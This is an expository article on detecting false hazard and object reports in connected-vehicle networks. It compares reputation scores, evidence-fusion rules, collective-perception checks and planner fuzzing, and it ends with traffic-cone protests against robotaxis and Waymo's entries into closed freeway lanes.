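A simple reputation score comes from online trading, where buyers rate sellers they have never met. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, based it on two counts: *r*, the amount of good feedback about somebody, and *s*, the amount of bad feedback. For hazard reports, *r* would be the number that proved true and *s* the number that proved false. The score is

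(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The score is a sender's true reports plus 1, divided by all its reports plus 2, and it estimates the chance that the next report will be true. A sender with seven true reports and one false one scores 8/10, or 0.8. A sender with no record scores 0.5. The added 1 and 2 work like one imaginary true report and one imaginary false one, so a newcomer's first true report raises the score only to 0.67.

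Jøsang and Ismail also give more weight to feedback from reputable people and less to old feedback. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, each piece of feedback loses a tenth of its weight whenever a new one arrives.

People can exploit reputation scores. Three men once tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, but the buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had earned by making honest sales and rating each other favourably.

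A driver could build up a high score with true pothole reports and then lie about a crash. After 48 true pothole reports, the driver's score is 49/50, or 0.98, and a false crash report lowers it only to 49/51, or 0.96. With the forgetting factor, the false report lowers the score more, from 0.92 to 0.83, but ten more true pothole reports raise it to 0.89.

Jøsang and Ismail suggested giving more weight to feedback on expensive transactions, so that a seller could not hide one large fraud behind many tiny sales. The equivalent on the road is to give more weight to serious hazards. *A Fuzzy Reward and Punishment Scheme for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (Shahariar and Phillips, 2024) partly does this. When drivers disagree about a hazard, a roadside unit sets rewards and punishments according to the severity of the incident, the drivers' past behaviour and its confidence in the ruling. But the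 simulated drivers lie less as their scores rise, so the simulation doesn't test a driver who raises a score in order to lie.

### Making serious lies expensive

*IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) is a reputation system for V2X networks, designed to counter drivers who are honest about trivial events and lie about serious ones. Every vehicle within 250 metres of an event is a witness and broadcasts what it sees every five seconds, even if it sees no hazard. It also compares other vehicles' reports with its own observation and keeps a trust value between 0 and 1 for each sender, starting at 0.5.

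Each event has a severity, *S_E*, and a location criticality, *S_L*, both between 0 and 1. IPEK combines them as

*CF* = *S_E* + *S_L* − *S_E* × *S_L*

This is the formula for the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. A serious crash on a quiet street (0.9 and 0.2) and a pothole outside a school (0.2 and 0.9) both get 0.92. A pothole on a quiet street (0.2 and 0.2) gets 0.36.

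A true report raises the sender's trust by a fraction of the gap between that trust and 1. This fraction, the reward rate, is 0.15 × (0.6 *S_E* + 0.4 *S_L*), which is 3% for the pothole on the quiet street and 13.5% for a crash outside a school. A false report removes a share of the sender's existing trust equal to five times the reward rate multiplied by *CF*, or about 67% for the crash outside the school.

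The table shows how much trust a sender at 0.80 loses after one lie, and how many true reports of potholes on quiet streets would restore it.

| Subject of the lie | *CF* | Trust after the lie | True pothole reports needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pothole on a quiet street | 0.36 | 0.76 | 7 |
| Pothole outside a school | 0.92 | 0.54 | 28 |
| Crash on a quiet street | 0.92 | 0.46 | 33 |
| Crash outside a school | 0.99 | 0.27 | 43 |

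Under the basic beta score, a sender at 0.8 with eight reports needs only four true reports to recover from any lie.

Honest witnesses also make mistakes, especially from a distance. In the simulation, a vehicle has almost no chance of misjudging an event right beside it and a 10% chance at 250 metres. IPEK therefore reduces the penalty when either vehicle was far away, to 64% of its full size if both were at the edge of that range. Even without this reduction, an honest sender whom witnesses judge to be wrong 5% of the time drifts towards a trust value of about 0.79 on the most serious events and 0.91 on trivial ones.

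### Witnesses who lie about one another

The witnesses send their trust values through roadside units to a central authority, which combines them every 50 seconds into one global score per vehicle. Attackers can also cheat here by praising one another, like the eBay sellers, and giving honest vehicles a trust value of 0.

A single rating of 0 doesn't show that a witness is lying, because an honest witness who has just caught a serious lie would also report a very low value. But an honest witness disagrees with other witnesses about only a few vehicles, whereas a colluding attacker disagrees about nearly all of them. For each vehicle that at least three witnesses have rated, the authority finds the median rating. For each witness who has rated at least three such vehicles, it then calculates how far the witness's ratings are from those medians on average.

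Each witness starts with a credibility of 1. If an attacker gives a rating of 0 to several honest vehicles whose median rating is 0.8, the average gap is 0.8. An average gap of 0.5 or more halves a witness's credibility in that round, so after three such rounds the attacker's credibility is 0.125. A witness who rates ten vehicles and differs from the median by 0.5 on only one has an average gap of 0.05 and keeps a credibility of at least 0.9.

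The authority weights each witness's ratings by the product of the witness's credibility and global score. The median is a good reference only when most of the witnesses rating a vehicle are honest.

### Combining evidence that conflicts

The authority then has to merge ratings that may conflict. IPEK does this with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of reasoning that can leave some of the evidence uncommitted. It divides the evidence about a vehicle among "trusted", "risky" and "unsure", in shares that add up to 1.

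Suppose Mia's car has a weight of 0.8 and gives another car a trust value of 0.9. Multiplying the two puts 0.72 on "trusted". The rest of the weight, 0.08, goes to "risky", and the 0.20 needed to reach 1 goes to "unsure". Leo's car has a weight of 0.5 and gives the same car a trust value of 0.2, which puts 0.10 on "trusted", 0.40 on "risky" and 0.50 on "unsure".

To combine the two witnesses' evidence, the authority multiplies each part of Mia's by each part of Leo's. A product counts towards "trusted" if both parts are "trusted", or if one is "trusted" and the other "unsure". This gives 0.72 × 0.10 + 0.72 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.452. The same method gives 0.152 for "risky". The product of the two "unsure" parts is 0.10, which counts as "unsure". The remaining 0.296 is conflict, from products where one part is "trusted" and the other "risky".

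Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest until it adds up to 1. Yager's rule moves the conflict to "unsure".

| Evidence about the car | Trusted | Risky | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Mia's car | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| From Leo's car | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Combined by Dempster's rule | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Combined by Yager's rule | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The car's global score is the "trusted" part plus half of the "unsure" part. This gives 0.71 under Dempster's rule and 0.65 under Yager's. With Yager's rule, the order of combination affects the result, so IPEK starts with the most trusted witnesses.

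The rules differ most when the authority has made a mistake. Suppose attackers have persuaded it that an honest car is entirely "risky", and evidence like that from Mia's car then arrives every round. Under Dempster's rule the car stays "risky" forever, because the rule discards all evidence that contradicts the existing belief. Under Yager's rule the car's score rises from 0 to 0.36 after one round and 0.69 after two.

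The authority revokes a vehicle whose score stays below a cutoff for three rounds in a row, and other vehicles then ignore its reports. IPEK also shifts a score further towards "risky" when a round's evidence is mostly negative, but Abasıkeleş-Turgut found this made little difference.

### Eight simulated attacks

Abasıkeleş-Turgut simulated 150 vehicles for 1,000 seconds on a street grid two kilometres square. Forty events switched on and off at fixed places. Ten were trivial, ten were serious in both type and location, and twenty were serious in only one of the two. The trivial events recurred often, so attackers had many chances to earn trust.

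The attackers hid real hazards by reporting that nothing was there. Some did this at severe events, some at critical locations, some during half of every 40-second period, and some at every opportunity. Abasıkeleş-Turgut tested each strategy with both honest and corrupted feedback about other vehicles, for a total of eight attacks. Attackers made up 10% to 40% of vehicles, and they all knew one another and colluded.

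The study compared IPEK with the beta score and with TCEMD, a 2020 scheme that recalculates trust from scratch each round. The table applies the average results to a fleet of 38 attackers and 112 honest vehicles. It covers the attack that IPEK targets, which combines lies about severe events with corrupted feedback.

| System | Attackers revoked | Honest vehicles revoked | Average delay before revoking an attacker |
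|---|---|---|---|
| IPEK | 34 | 9 | 251 s |
| Beta score | 29 | 24 | 207 s |
| TCEMD | 30 | 44 | 256 s |

Across all eight attacks with up to 25% attackers, IPEK wrongly revoked 0.9% to 15.5% of honest vehicles, compared with 7.8% to 49.7% for the beta score and 26.0% to 41.4% for TCEMD.

Part of this advantage comes from the test design. Abasıkeleş-Turgut chose each system's cutoff for one attack and kept it for the others. When attackers lied constantly and corrupted their feedback, the beta score ranked vehicles almost as well as IPEK did, but with its fixed cutoff it flagged half of the honest ones. The tested version of the beta score also had no forgetting factor and gave no extra weight to serious events, although Jøsang and Ismail had proposed both.

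A fairer test of the main idea compares IPEK with a copy that treats all events alike. When both versions wrongly revoked 2% of honest vehicles, IPEK caught 74.5% of the attackers who lied about severe events, and the copy caught 58.9%. The copy did slightly better against attackers who lied on a timer, regardless of severity. The credibility test was more important, because without it IPEK wrongly revoked 43% of honest vehicles, even with its cutoff adjusted.

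Dempster's rule usually performed better than Yager's when honest vehicles clearly outnumbered attackers. In the attack shown in the table, it wrongly revoked 1.0% of honest vehicles, compared with 7.8% for Yager's rule. But its failures were worse. In 120 runs with corrupted feedback and up to about 30% attackers, Dempster's rule ranked attackers above honest vehicles 12 times, while Yager's did so once. Abasıkeleş-Turgut chose Yager's rule for this reason and because it usually revoked attackers sooner.

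Even so, IPEK took about four minutes to revoke an attacker in the main test. If the authority acted after one bad round instead of three, the delay would fall to 137 seconds, but 21.4% of honest vehicles would lose their standing.

The attackers never invented a hazard, so the results concern missed hazards, not false alarms. A passing vehicle could in principle penalise a report of an invented crash in the same way, by comparing it with what the vehicle sees. But if the report keeps drivers away, there may be no witness, as with false closures on Waze.

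### The limit of about one third

When attackers lied about events but gave honest feedback about other vehicles, IPEK remained reliable even when 40% of vehicles were attackers. It caught at least 95% of them and wrongly revoked fewer than 1.4% of honest vehicles. When attackers also gave dishonest feedback, all three systems failed once attackers made up about a third of the vehicles. The table below groups those runs by the actual share of attackers.

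| Attackers' share of vehicles | Honest vehicles revoked by IPEK | By the beta score | By TCEMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 3% | 15% | 33% |
| 21–28% | 12% | 33% | 40% |
| 29–32% | 19% | 36% | 41% |
| 33–36% | 53% | 51% | 58% |
| 37–40% | 73% | 66% | 68% |
| 41–44% | 94% | 74% | 85% |
| Over 44% | 99% | 86% | 95% |

The system breaks down well before attackers are a majority of all vehicles because only the witnesses of an event rate its reporters. If a third of vehicles are attackers, a random group of five witnesses will include at least three attackers about 21% of the time. If 10% are attackers, this happens less than 1% of the time. When attackers hold a majority in a group, they set the median, and the credibility test lowers the credibility of honest witnesses. Wrongly revoking honest vehicles then leaves fewer honest witnesses for the next round.

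A real city is unlikely to have so many colluding drivers, but on a quiet road a few would be enough to mislead the system. If fewer than three witnesses rate a vehicle, IPEK has no median for it and the credibility test can't use those ratings. The simulated streets were not congested, but their traffic still produced about 24,000 reports in under 17 minutes.

### A lasting identity and a private journey

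IPEK assumes that each vehicle always uses the same identity, that messages within radio range always arrive, and that the central authority is honest and always reachable. Abasıkeleş-Turgut notes that lost messages could change the results, since they could delay the feedback that revocation depends on. The identity assumption is harder to satisfy, because cars on real V2X networks change pseudonym certificates to avoid tracking.

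If a receiver can't recognise a car from one week to the next, it can't look up the car's record. And if the car can get a truly new identity, it can escape a bad record, as Jøsang and Ismail warned about online traders. An unknown vehicle in IPEK starts at 0.5, above the cutoff of 0.39 used in the tests, so a caught liar would benefit from taking a new identity.

The authority could keep a private list linking each car's pseudonyms, but it would then learn a lot about where people go. In the simulation, each vehicle sent feedback about once every six seconds on average, and each message placed its sender within 250 metres of a particular event. In their survey of trust models, Shahariar and Phillips call for both anonymous communication and trustworthy announcements, which are hard to combine in a system like IPEK.

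Shahariar and Phillips's 2024 scheme suggests a partial answer. A tamper-proof device in each car keeps the driver's score and limits what the driver can send. Drivers with scores below 0.5 can make only some kinds of announcement, those below 0.25 can't relay messages, and those at 0.05 lose access. Receivers don't have to look up the sender's history, so they may not need to recognise the sender. But roadside units still have to identify the drivers in a dispute, and the scheme depends on nobody tampering with the device.

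### Trusting the report instead of the sender

In *On Data-Centric Trust Establishment in Ephemeral Ad Hoc Networks* (2008), Raya, Papadimitratos and colleagues argued that vehicles meet too briefly to rely on trust in senders alone. A driver approaching ice needs to know whether the ice is there, and who reported it is largely irrelevant. The team therefore proposed giving each piece of data a trust level.

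A report's weight depends on the type of sender, the sender's reliability for that kind of event, how recent the report is, and how close the sender was to the event. A police car, for example, deserves more trust than a private one. The receiver can give zero weight to reports from a sender whose credentials the authority has revoked. It then combines all the weighted reports about the event. The method can use a reputation score as an input but doesn't need one.

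Raya and colleagues compared five ways of combining reports. Suppose a police car's report of a crash has a weight of 0.9, and two private cars' reports of a clear road have a weight of 0.6 each.

| Method | Support for a crash | Support for a clear road | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.33 | 0.67 | Clear |
| Most trusted report | 0.90 | 0.60 | Crash |
| Weighted vote | 0.30 | 0.40 | Clear |
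| Bayesian inference, with a crash as likely as not beforehand | 0.80 | 0.20 | Crash |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | 0.59 | 0.34 | Crash |

The same three reports therefore lead to different decisions, so the choice of method matters as much as the weights. The Bayesian method also assumes that the reports are independent. Raya and colleagues assumed this to keep the mathematics manageable, and acknowledged that a receiver can't tell which reports depend on others.

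This approach works with changing pseudonyms, because a certificate can show that the sender is a police car without showing which one. A patient liar also gains no extra trust from months of true pothole reports, unless the designers add a reputation score. But a liar's report from a private car near the scene gets the same weight as an honest driver's, and the approach can correct the lie only if other reports contradict it.

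### Robots that outvote the honest ones

A third possibility is to judge senders by evidence that doesn't depend on their reports. Cavorsi, Akgün and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots*, tested this with small robots on a model road network. The robots drove in a loop between two points about 4.5 metres apart, along six road segments. Each reported to a central computer whether its segment had traffic, defined as at least two robots.

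Of the 11 robots, five were honest, three were malicious and three were fake identities that the malicious ones had created. The malicious robots knew the true conditions and reported the opposite 99% of the time. The honest ones had noisy position data, so they reported traffic on a clear segment 8% of the time and missed real traffic 21% of the time.

The central computer also looked for fake identities by comparing the Wi-Fi signals that carried the reports, similar to the radio check for fake cars on V2X networks. Honest robots passed this check 83.5% of the time, and malicious or fake ones passed 16.9% of the time. With five honest identities out of 11, one chosen at random has a 45% chance of being honest. That chance rises to 80% if the identity passes the check and falls to 14% if it fails.

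Cavorsi and colleagues used this evidence in two ways. Their two-stage method uses the signals alone to choose which robots to trust, then weighs only those robots' reports. It needs an estimate of the largest possible share of malicious robots. Their joint method, which needs no such estimate, uses signals and reports together to find the most likely combination of who is lying, how often they lie and whether there is traffic.

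The 15-minute experiment produced 61,233 decisions.

| Method | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Trust every robot | 52.0% |
| Reputation from the last report | 50.8% |
| Reputation from the last five reports | 49.1% |
| Always answer "no traffic" | 35.7% |
| Two-stage method | 30.5% |
| Joint method | 29.0% |
| Know exactly which robots are honest | 19.5% |

The reputation methods failed because they compared each robot with the group's decision, and liars often controlled the group. The experiment was also not a strong test of reputation in general, because a record of five reports is very short at 30 decisions a second. The signal-based methods did clearly better, but they beat always answering "no traffic" by only five to seven percentage points. They had little useful information in the 28.1% of decisions where every reporting robot was malicious.

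In a separate simulation with ten robots, both signal-based methods still worked when most of the robots were malicious. The two-stage method reached its limit when about 80% were malicious. Honest robots passed the signal check 80% of the time and malicious ones 20%. With two honest robots and eight malicious ones, an average of 1.6 of each would pass, so the trusted reports would be no better than a coin toss. Beyond that point, the method ignores every report and relies on how common traffic usually is.

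The signal check depends on liars using several identities, and on a real road, honest cars in a line could confuse it. A driver who lies from one car under one identity sends a normal signal, so the check couldn't expose the patient liar that IPEK targets. IPEK's own tests excluded fake identities. To get past the one-third limit, Abasıkeleş-Turgut plans to add observations from roadside equipment, which could contradict a false report no matter how many identities sent it.

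## Checking a reported object against what others can see

A roadside sensor, or any other car with a view of the spot, could contradict a false report. Vehicles get the data for this check through collective perception, which some researchers call collaborative or cooperative perception. Each vehicle broadcasts a list of the objects its own sensors detect, including pedestrians and cars that have no radio.

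An insider can falsify the list by adding a ghost object or by leaving out a real one. An omission is dangerous if the receiver assumes that the road is clear wherever no object is listed.

### Confirm, contradict or cannot see

Suppose a car reports a van stopped beyond a bend. If a second car also detects the van, that confirms the report. If the second car has a clear view of the spot and detects nothing, that contradicts the report. If a truck blocks its view, detecting nothing neither confirms nor contradicts the report.

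A car with a clear view of an empty road and a car stuck behind a truck would both send lists without the reported van. Only the first car's list is evidence that the van isn't there, so the receiver needs to know what each car could see.

The European message format can carry that information. According to a 2021 analysis for Qualcomm by Ansari and colleagues, a message gives the sender's position and heading and the range and angle of its sensors. It can also list areas the sender has found empty.

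Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, work out what each car can see from its lidar data. Their software follows each laser beam until it hits something and treats the area behind as hidden. Earlier systems treated everything within a fixed circle around a car as visible to it, so they could penalise an honest car for not reporting an object hidden behind a truck.

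*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on each sender to declare what it can see. When a sender doesn't list a reported object, that counts against the report only if the sender declared that spot visible and its message arrived. A dishonest car could avoid contradicting a report by declaring that it can't see the spot. The team left this out of its tests because such a car withholds information without supplying anything false, but the receiver still has one fewer sender to check the report against.

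### Turning views into a probability

An occupancy grid divides a map of the road into small cells and gives each cell a probability of being occupied. Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, start every cell at 0.5 and update it with each car's observation, using Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the cell is occupied divided by the probability that it is free:

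new odds = old odds × (chance of this observation if the cell is occupied) / (chance of it if the cell is free)

Suppose each car's sensors detect a van in a cell 90% of the time when one is there, and wrongly detect one 5% of the time when the cell is empty. An observation of a van then multiplies the odds that one is there by 0.90/0.05, or 18. An observation of an empty cell multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 1/9.5. A car that can't see the cell has no observation to report whether or not a van is there, so the odds stay the same.

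In the table, car A reports a van. Cars B and C are behind a truck, and car D has a clear view and detects nothing. The last column shows what happens if the receiver wrongly assumes that every car that doesn't report the van has seen an empty cell.

| Car added | Probability of a van | Probability if every silence counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A reports a van | 0.95 | 0.95 |
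| B, view blocked | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| C, view blocked | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| D, clear view, no van | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The wrong method almost dismisses a van that may be real before any car with a view of the reported location has contradicted A. The correct method leaves the receiver unsure after D's observation, which is reasonable when one car's report contradicts another's.

The result depends heavily on the starting value. Most of a road is empty at any moment, and if the cell started at 0.01, A's report would raise it only to 0.15. The calculation is also vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and the 5% error rate accounts for sensor mistakes but not for drivers who lie.

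### Six cars at a roundabout

Antonopoulos and colleagues tested their grid at a roundabout, using the CARLA driving simulator with a real vehicle connected to it. Their software estimates each connected car's position from that car's own measurements, works out which cells the car can see, and then combines all the cars' observations. Each cell's probability resets to 0.5 at every time step, although the team plans to carry probabilities over from one step to the next.

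The team compared one car alone with groups of three and six cars that shared data, and added position errors with a standard deviation of up to 2 metres.

| Cars sharing data | Area in view | Occupied cells found, no error | Occupied cells found, 2 m error | "Occupied" cells that were right, no error | "Occupied" cells that were right, 2 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 82% | 72% | 94% | 74% |
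| 3 | 64% | 92% | 80% | 83% | 68% |
| 6 | 86% | 94% | 81% | 88% | 70% |

Shared perception more than tripled the area in view and reduced missed hazards, but a larger share of the cells it marked as occupied were empty. Antonopoulos and colleagues describe it as more tolerant of position errors. It found more occupied cells than a single car at every error level, but its lead shrank from 12 percentage points to about 9 as the errors grew.

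The team proposes checks for contradictions but did not evaluate them, and none of the simulated cars sent deliberately false reports. One check looks for cars that report objects they could not have seen. Others compare reports from cars whose views overlap. A car that disagrees with two or more others is more suspect than one that disagrees with a single car. The team also assumed that every message arrived, so the results don't account for radio losses.

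A cell's value can be near 0.5 because nobody has seen the cell or because witnesses disagree about it. The best response may differ between the two cases, so a vehicle needs to keep the observations as well as the final number.

### Ghost objects without a liar

Ghost objects can also appear without an attack. If two cars report the same van at positions several metres apart, the receiving car may register two vans. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) reports that errors in satellite positioning were enough to produce ghost vehicles, with an average of four in one noisy test.

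More observers don't always solve this. In *Fusion or Confusion* (2026), increasing the share of connected vehicles added few ghost objects when the sensors were accurate, but could add many when they were inaccurate, especially if positioning was also poor. A detector therefore has to allow for position errors, as SCA's revised checks on status messages do.

### Comparing maps of free space

MISO-V, a detector published in 2021, uses the receiving car's own sensors to check objects that other cars report. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof of Traffic* (Tao, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2023), MISO-V verified 80% of the data at a simulated T-junction, with a false positive rate of 20% and no waiting time. But the car doesn't need others to report most of the objects it can check with its own sensors.

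*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023; presented at USENIX Security 2024) describes a system, CAD, that uses the other cars' views as well. Each car shares a map that marks every area as free, occupied or unknown. An area is unknown if something blocks the car's view of it or if it is more than about 50 metres away.

CAD first looks for places that one car marks as free and another as occupied. It marks these as unknown in a combined map, unless the receiver's own sensors clearly show which is right. It then compares the combined map with the final list of detected objects. A listed object in free space may be a ghost, and an occupied area with no listed object suggests somebody has hidden one. Small mismatches don't raise an alarm.

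The cars' sensors don't all scan at the same time, so CAD also has to adjust each object's position to where it should be at the time of comparison. In a test with timing errors and a false positive rate below 5%, CAD detected 60% of ghost objects and 40% of missing ones with this correction, but only 35% and 15% without it.

The main test used 300 simulated scenes with a ghost object and 300 with a hidden one, each with three to five connected cars, one of which sent false data. Zhang and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 91.5% with false positives below 3%, but only 81% to 84% when they break the results down by type of attack. The lower range is the safer guide because it comes from separate results for each type.

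Most of CAD's detection ability came from the receiver's own sensors. When the team counted both false data and unintentional detection errors, sharing maps raised the detection rate by 7 to 14 percentage points. Pedestrians were harder to check than cars because small map errors matter more for small objects, and about 14% of CAD's pedestrian checks gave false positives.

The team also recorded eight scenes with three real cars at Mcity and replayed them with false data. In one, a car turning right received a report of a vehicle in its blind spot. Another car could see that the blind spot was empty, and CAD identified the false vehicle when it was 15 metres away. Across the scenes, CAD raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a possible collision or hard braking. A car that began braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared could stop from about 38 km/h in 1.5 seconds.

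CAD can use a majority vote to identify the car sending false data, but Zhang and colleagues say this works poorly unless most connected cars on the road are honest. Detection also gets harder as false data become subtler. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports that existing defences caught fewer than 13% of a newer set of false data. A check focused on objects that affect a car's next move caught 58% to 84%, with 5% false positives.

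### One false object among many true ones

Hallyburton and Pajic's system, MATE, gives trust scores to both the cars and the objects they report. A car gains trust when it reports objects that trusted cars also report, and an object gains trust when trusted cars report it. If a car should have seen an object but didn't list it, both lose some trust. In simulated city junctions with four sensor platforms, some of them fixed beside the road, MATE identified compromised senders with nearly 90% accuracy.

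A score for each car has the same weakness as a score earned with pothole reports, because correct reports of many real objects can hide a report of one that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues call this evidence dilution. Their system, SABER, keeps MATE's overall score but adds a separate score for each suspicious pairing of a car and an object. The lowest of these separate scores limits how much the car is trusted, so correct reports about other objects can't offset it.

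SABER compares each report with *q*, the trust in the object based on other cars' observations. It leaves the checked car's own reports out of *q*, since they would otherwise count as evidence for themselves. If the car reports the object, its agreement with the others is *q*; if it omits the object, the agreement is 1 − *q*. The weight of this evidence is proportional to |2*q* − 1|. For example, when the other cars strongly support an object and *q* is 0.9, a car that omits it has an agreement of only 0.1, and the evidence has 80% of its maximum weight. At *q* = 0.5, the other cars' observations don't help determine whether the object is there, so the evidence has no weight.

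Liu and colleagues tested this in 688 simulated cases, each with a group of three to five cars. One car in each group sent false data for ten sensor frames, or about a second. In one condition, the cars shared lists of objects and the car sending false data falsified a single object.

| System | Liars flagged, real object left out | Honest cars flagged | Liars flagged, ghost object added | Honest cars flagged |
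|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% | 100% | 5.6% |

MATE caught slightly more omissions than SABER but flagged four times as many honest cars, and it missed most ghost objects. A new ghost has no history for other cars' reports to contradict, and in MATE the lying car's own reports help to support it. When SABER was changed to include the accused car's reports in *q*, it caught no ghosts at the same cutoff. Adjusting the cutoff restored detection, but this version then flagged more honest cars than the full system.

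SABER needs time because it looks for contradictions that persist. It detected ghosts in shared object lists much better when the false data lasted ten frames instead of seven. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss false data lasting only one or two frames, or a liar who keeps switching targets.

### The honest lone witness

Suppose only one car can see a child standing between two parked vans. That car's report is true and urgent, but no other car repeats it. A system that judges a report by how many cars make it would reject the warning and mark the car as a source of false reports.

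Ansari and colleagues note that if car A reports an object in an area that car B should also see, and B doesn't list it, A may have invented the object or B may have left it out, so the disagreement makes both cars more suspect. They also describe a car that stops reporting objects it should see because someone has blinded its sensors from outside. A detector may then classify the victim as the offender. A camera covered in mud could have the same effect.

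The systems described above protect the witness in the parked-van example as long as they register that the other cars' views are blocked. In an occupancy grid, the probability that the space is occupied does not change when those cars don't report the object. In SABER, *q* stays near 0.5, so the lone report carries no penalty. MATE can give a doubtful object a low score, but Hallyburton and Pajic recommend flagging it for further scrutiny and keeping it in the system's memory. Trust in both the object and the witness can then recover if another car sees the object.

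The harder case is a real hazard that other cars can't detect even with a clear view. CAD marks an area as free if the only lidar points there are on the road surface, so it can mark ice, oil or a hole as free because nothing stands above the road. A car that skids on oil could truthfully report a danger in a place that every lidar map shows as free. In the occupancy calculation, a lidar observation of an empty cell should barely change the odds of oil, because lidar would probably give the same result with or without it. An observation that contradicts a report should count against it only if the other car's sensors could have detected that kind of hazard.

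Rules for saving radio capacity can also make a missing report misleading. When the channel is busy, the European rules allow cars to leave out objects that others have already reported. In the scenarios of *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, about 3.4 cars reported the same object on average. Ansari and colleagues warn that omitting such objects removes the duplicate reports that detectors need. A receiver could also mistake the omission for a contradiction.

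The Qualcomm team suggests that standards bodies balance saving capacity against keeping this evidence. It also proposes listing each car's sensing abilities in its certificate, so that a receiver wouldn't have to accept the sender's own description of them.

### One witness on an empty road

CAD can detect a false object only if at least one honest car can see the place where it was reported. In its simulated scenes, the honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the receiving car, because several connected cars were always nearby. On an empty road at night, there may be no other car for kilometres, and the receiving car would then have nothing to check a single report against.

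Tao and colleagues tried to confirm true reports rather than detect false ones. In their scheme, two cars that have seen the same vehicle each publish a cryptographic proof based on its number plate and its radio identity. A third car can check that the proofs match without learning the plate number. In a simulated day of traffic in Luxembourg, the scheme verified about 80% of observed vehicles at 7 a.m. and more than 96% in the evening rush, because in denser traffic a second car is more likely to have seen the same vehicle.

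The simulation assumed that every vehicle had a radio and a front camera, which favored the scheme. If only one honest car saw a vehicle, no other car could match its proof, while two dishonest cars could support each other's false reports. The scheme also can't prove that a place is empty, so it doesn't protect against a car that leaves out a real object.

If one car reports an object and another car with a clear view denies it, a receiver that trusts both equally can't tell which is right. In a doctoral poster at Sorbonne University, Zhang (2023) calls this a "word against word" conflict. Liu and colleagues concede that SABER can't settle such a dispute when the two cars have similar trust and equally strong evidence.

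Hallyburton and Pajic suggest giving some sources more trust from the start, so that they can outweigh unknown cars. A fixed roadside sensor that the road agency maintains would be a natural choice, and it would still be there when traffic is light. Where there is no such sensor, the approaching vehicle has to make the next independent observation itself, once the reported spot is within range of its cameras, radar or lidar.

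## Traffic cones: false ones obeyed, real closures missed

A vehicle that checks a reported hazard with its own sensors may find only a few traffic cones. Anyone can put down a cone, but a road crew working at night depends on drivers to respect it. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters used cones to stop driverless cars on clear streets. Between April and November 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes and construction zones at least 24 times.

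### Stopping for harmless objects

Researchers led from the University of California, Irvine, studied the first error in three behavioural planners from two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022, *Too Afraid to Drive*). A behavioural planner decides whether the vehicle should carry on, stop or change lanes once the sensors have identified what is around it.

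The team assumed that an attacker could only leave ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes, near the road. The car's sensors detect the box correctly, but its planner wrongly treats the harmless object as a reason not to proceed. The researchers called this a semantic denial-of-service vulnerability because the car stops providing its service even though nothing is broken.

A testing program can easily recognise a collision, but such errors are hard to find automatically because stopping is often the right thing to do. The team therefore wrote rules, called planning invariants, for situations in which the vehicle should keep going. Its tool, PlanFuzz, generated many scenes with harmless objects and looked for any that made a planner break a rule. It also measured how close each scene came to changing the planner's decision, and used this to choose which scenes to try next.

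PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws in the planners it tested, with no false positives. In demonstrations using simulation and recordings from a real vehicle, some vehicles stopped permanently on an empty road and others gave up a lane change. The study doesn't show how often commercial robotaxis stop needlessly, because companies such as Waymo use their own private software.

Better sensors wouldn't fix flaws of this kind, because the planner already has the right information about the object. It needs a more precise test of whether the object is in the way or could move into it. But a narrower rule has its own risk, because a planner that ignores every bicycle standing outside its lane will eventually ignore one that its owner is about to wheel into the road.

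### Cones as a protest

In July 2023 an activist group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people in San Francisco to stop driverless cars with traffic cones. The group objected to robotaxis blocking buses and emergency vehicles, and state regulators were about to vote on whether to let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand. Videos showed cars standing with their hazard lights on until somebody removed the cone. A human driver would have got out and moved it.

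The protesters didn't need to know how the software worked. Stopping is a reasonable response to an unexplained object very close to the car, and at low speed it rarely hurts anyone, although a stopped car can hold up traffic.

Waymo called the protest vandalism and said it would report interference with its cars to the police. Cruise said blocking its cars could cause congestion for residents. Both companies treated people's conduct as the problem, which was sensible up to a point, because protesters had to approach cars that carry cameras. On August 10 the regulators allowed both companies to charge for rides at all hours.

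### Twenty-four entries into closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of freeway testing, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Within months, it had problems with closures.

| Dates in 2026 | Waymo cars that entered | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo improved its handling of closures |
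| May 18 | 7, between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway pause, then a recall and new software |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8, into closed freeway lanes | New software on November 6 |
| November 9 | 3, into lanes closed with cones | State ban, national pause and another recall |

The true total is probably higher, since Waymo told NHTSA that it had considered "these and other events" when it restricted freeway driving in May.

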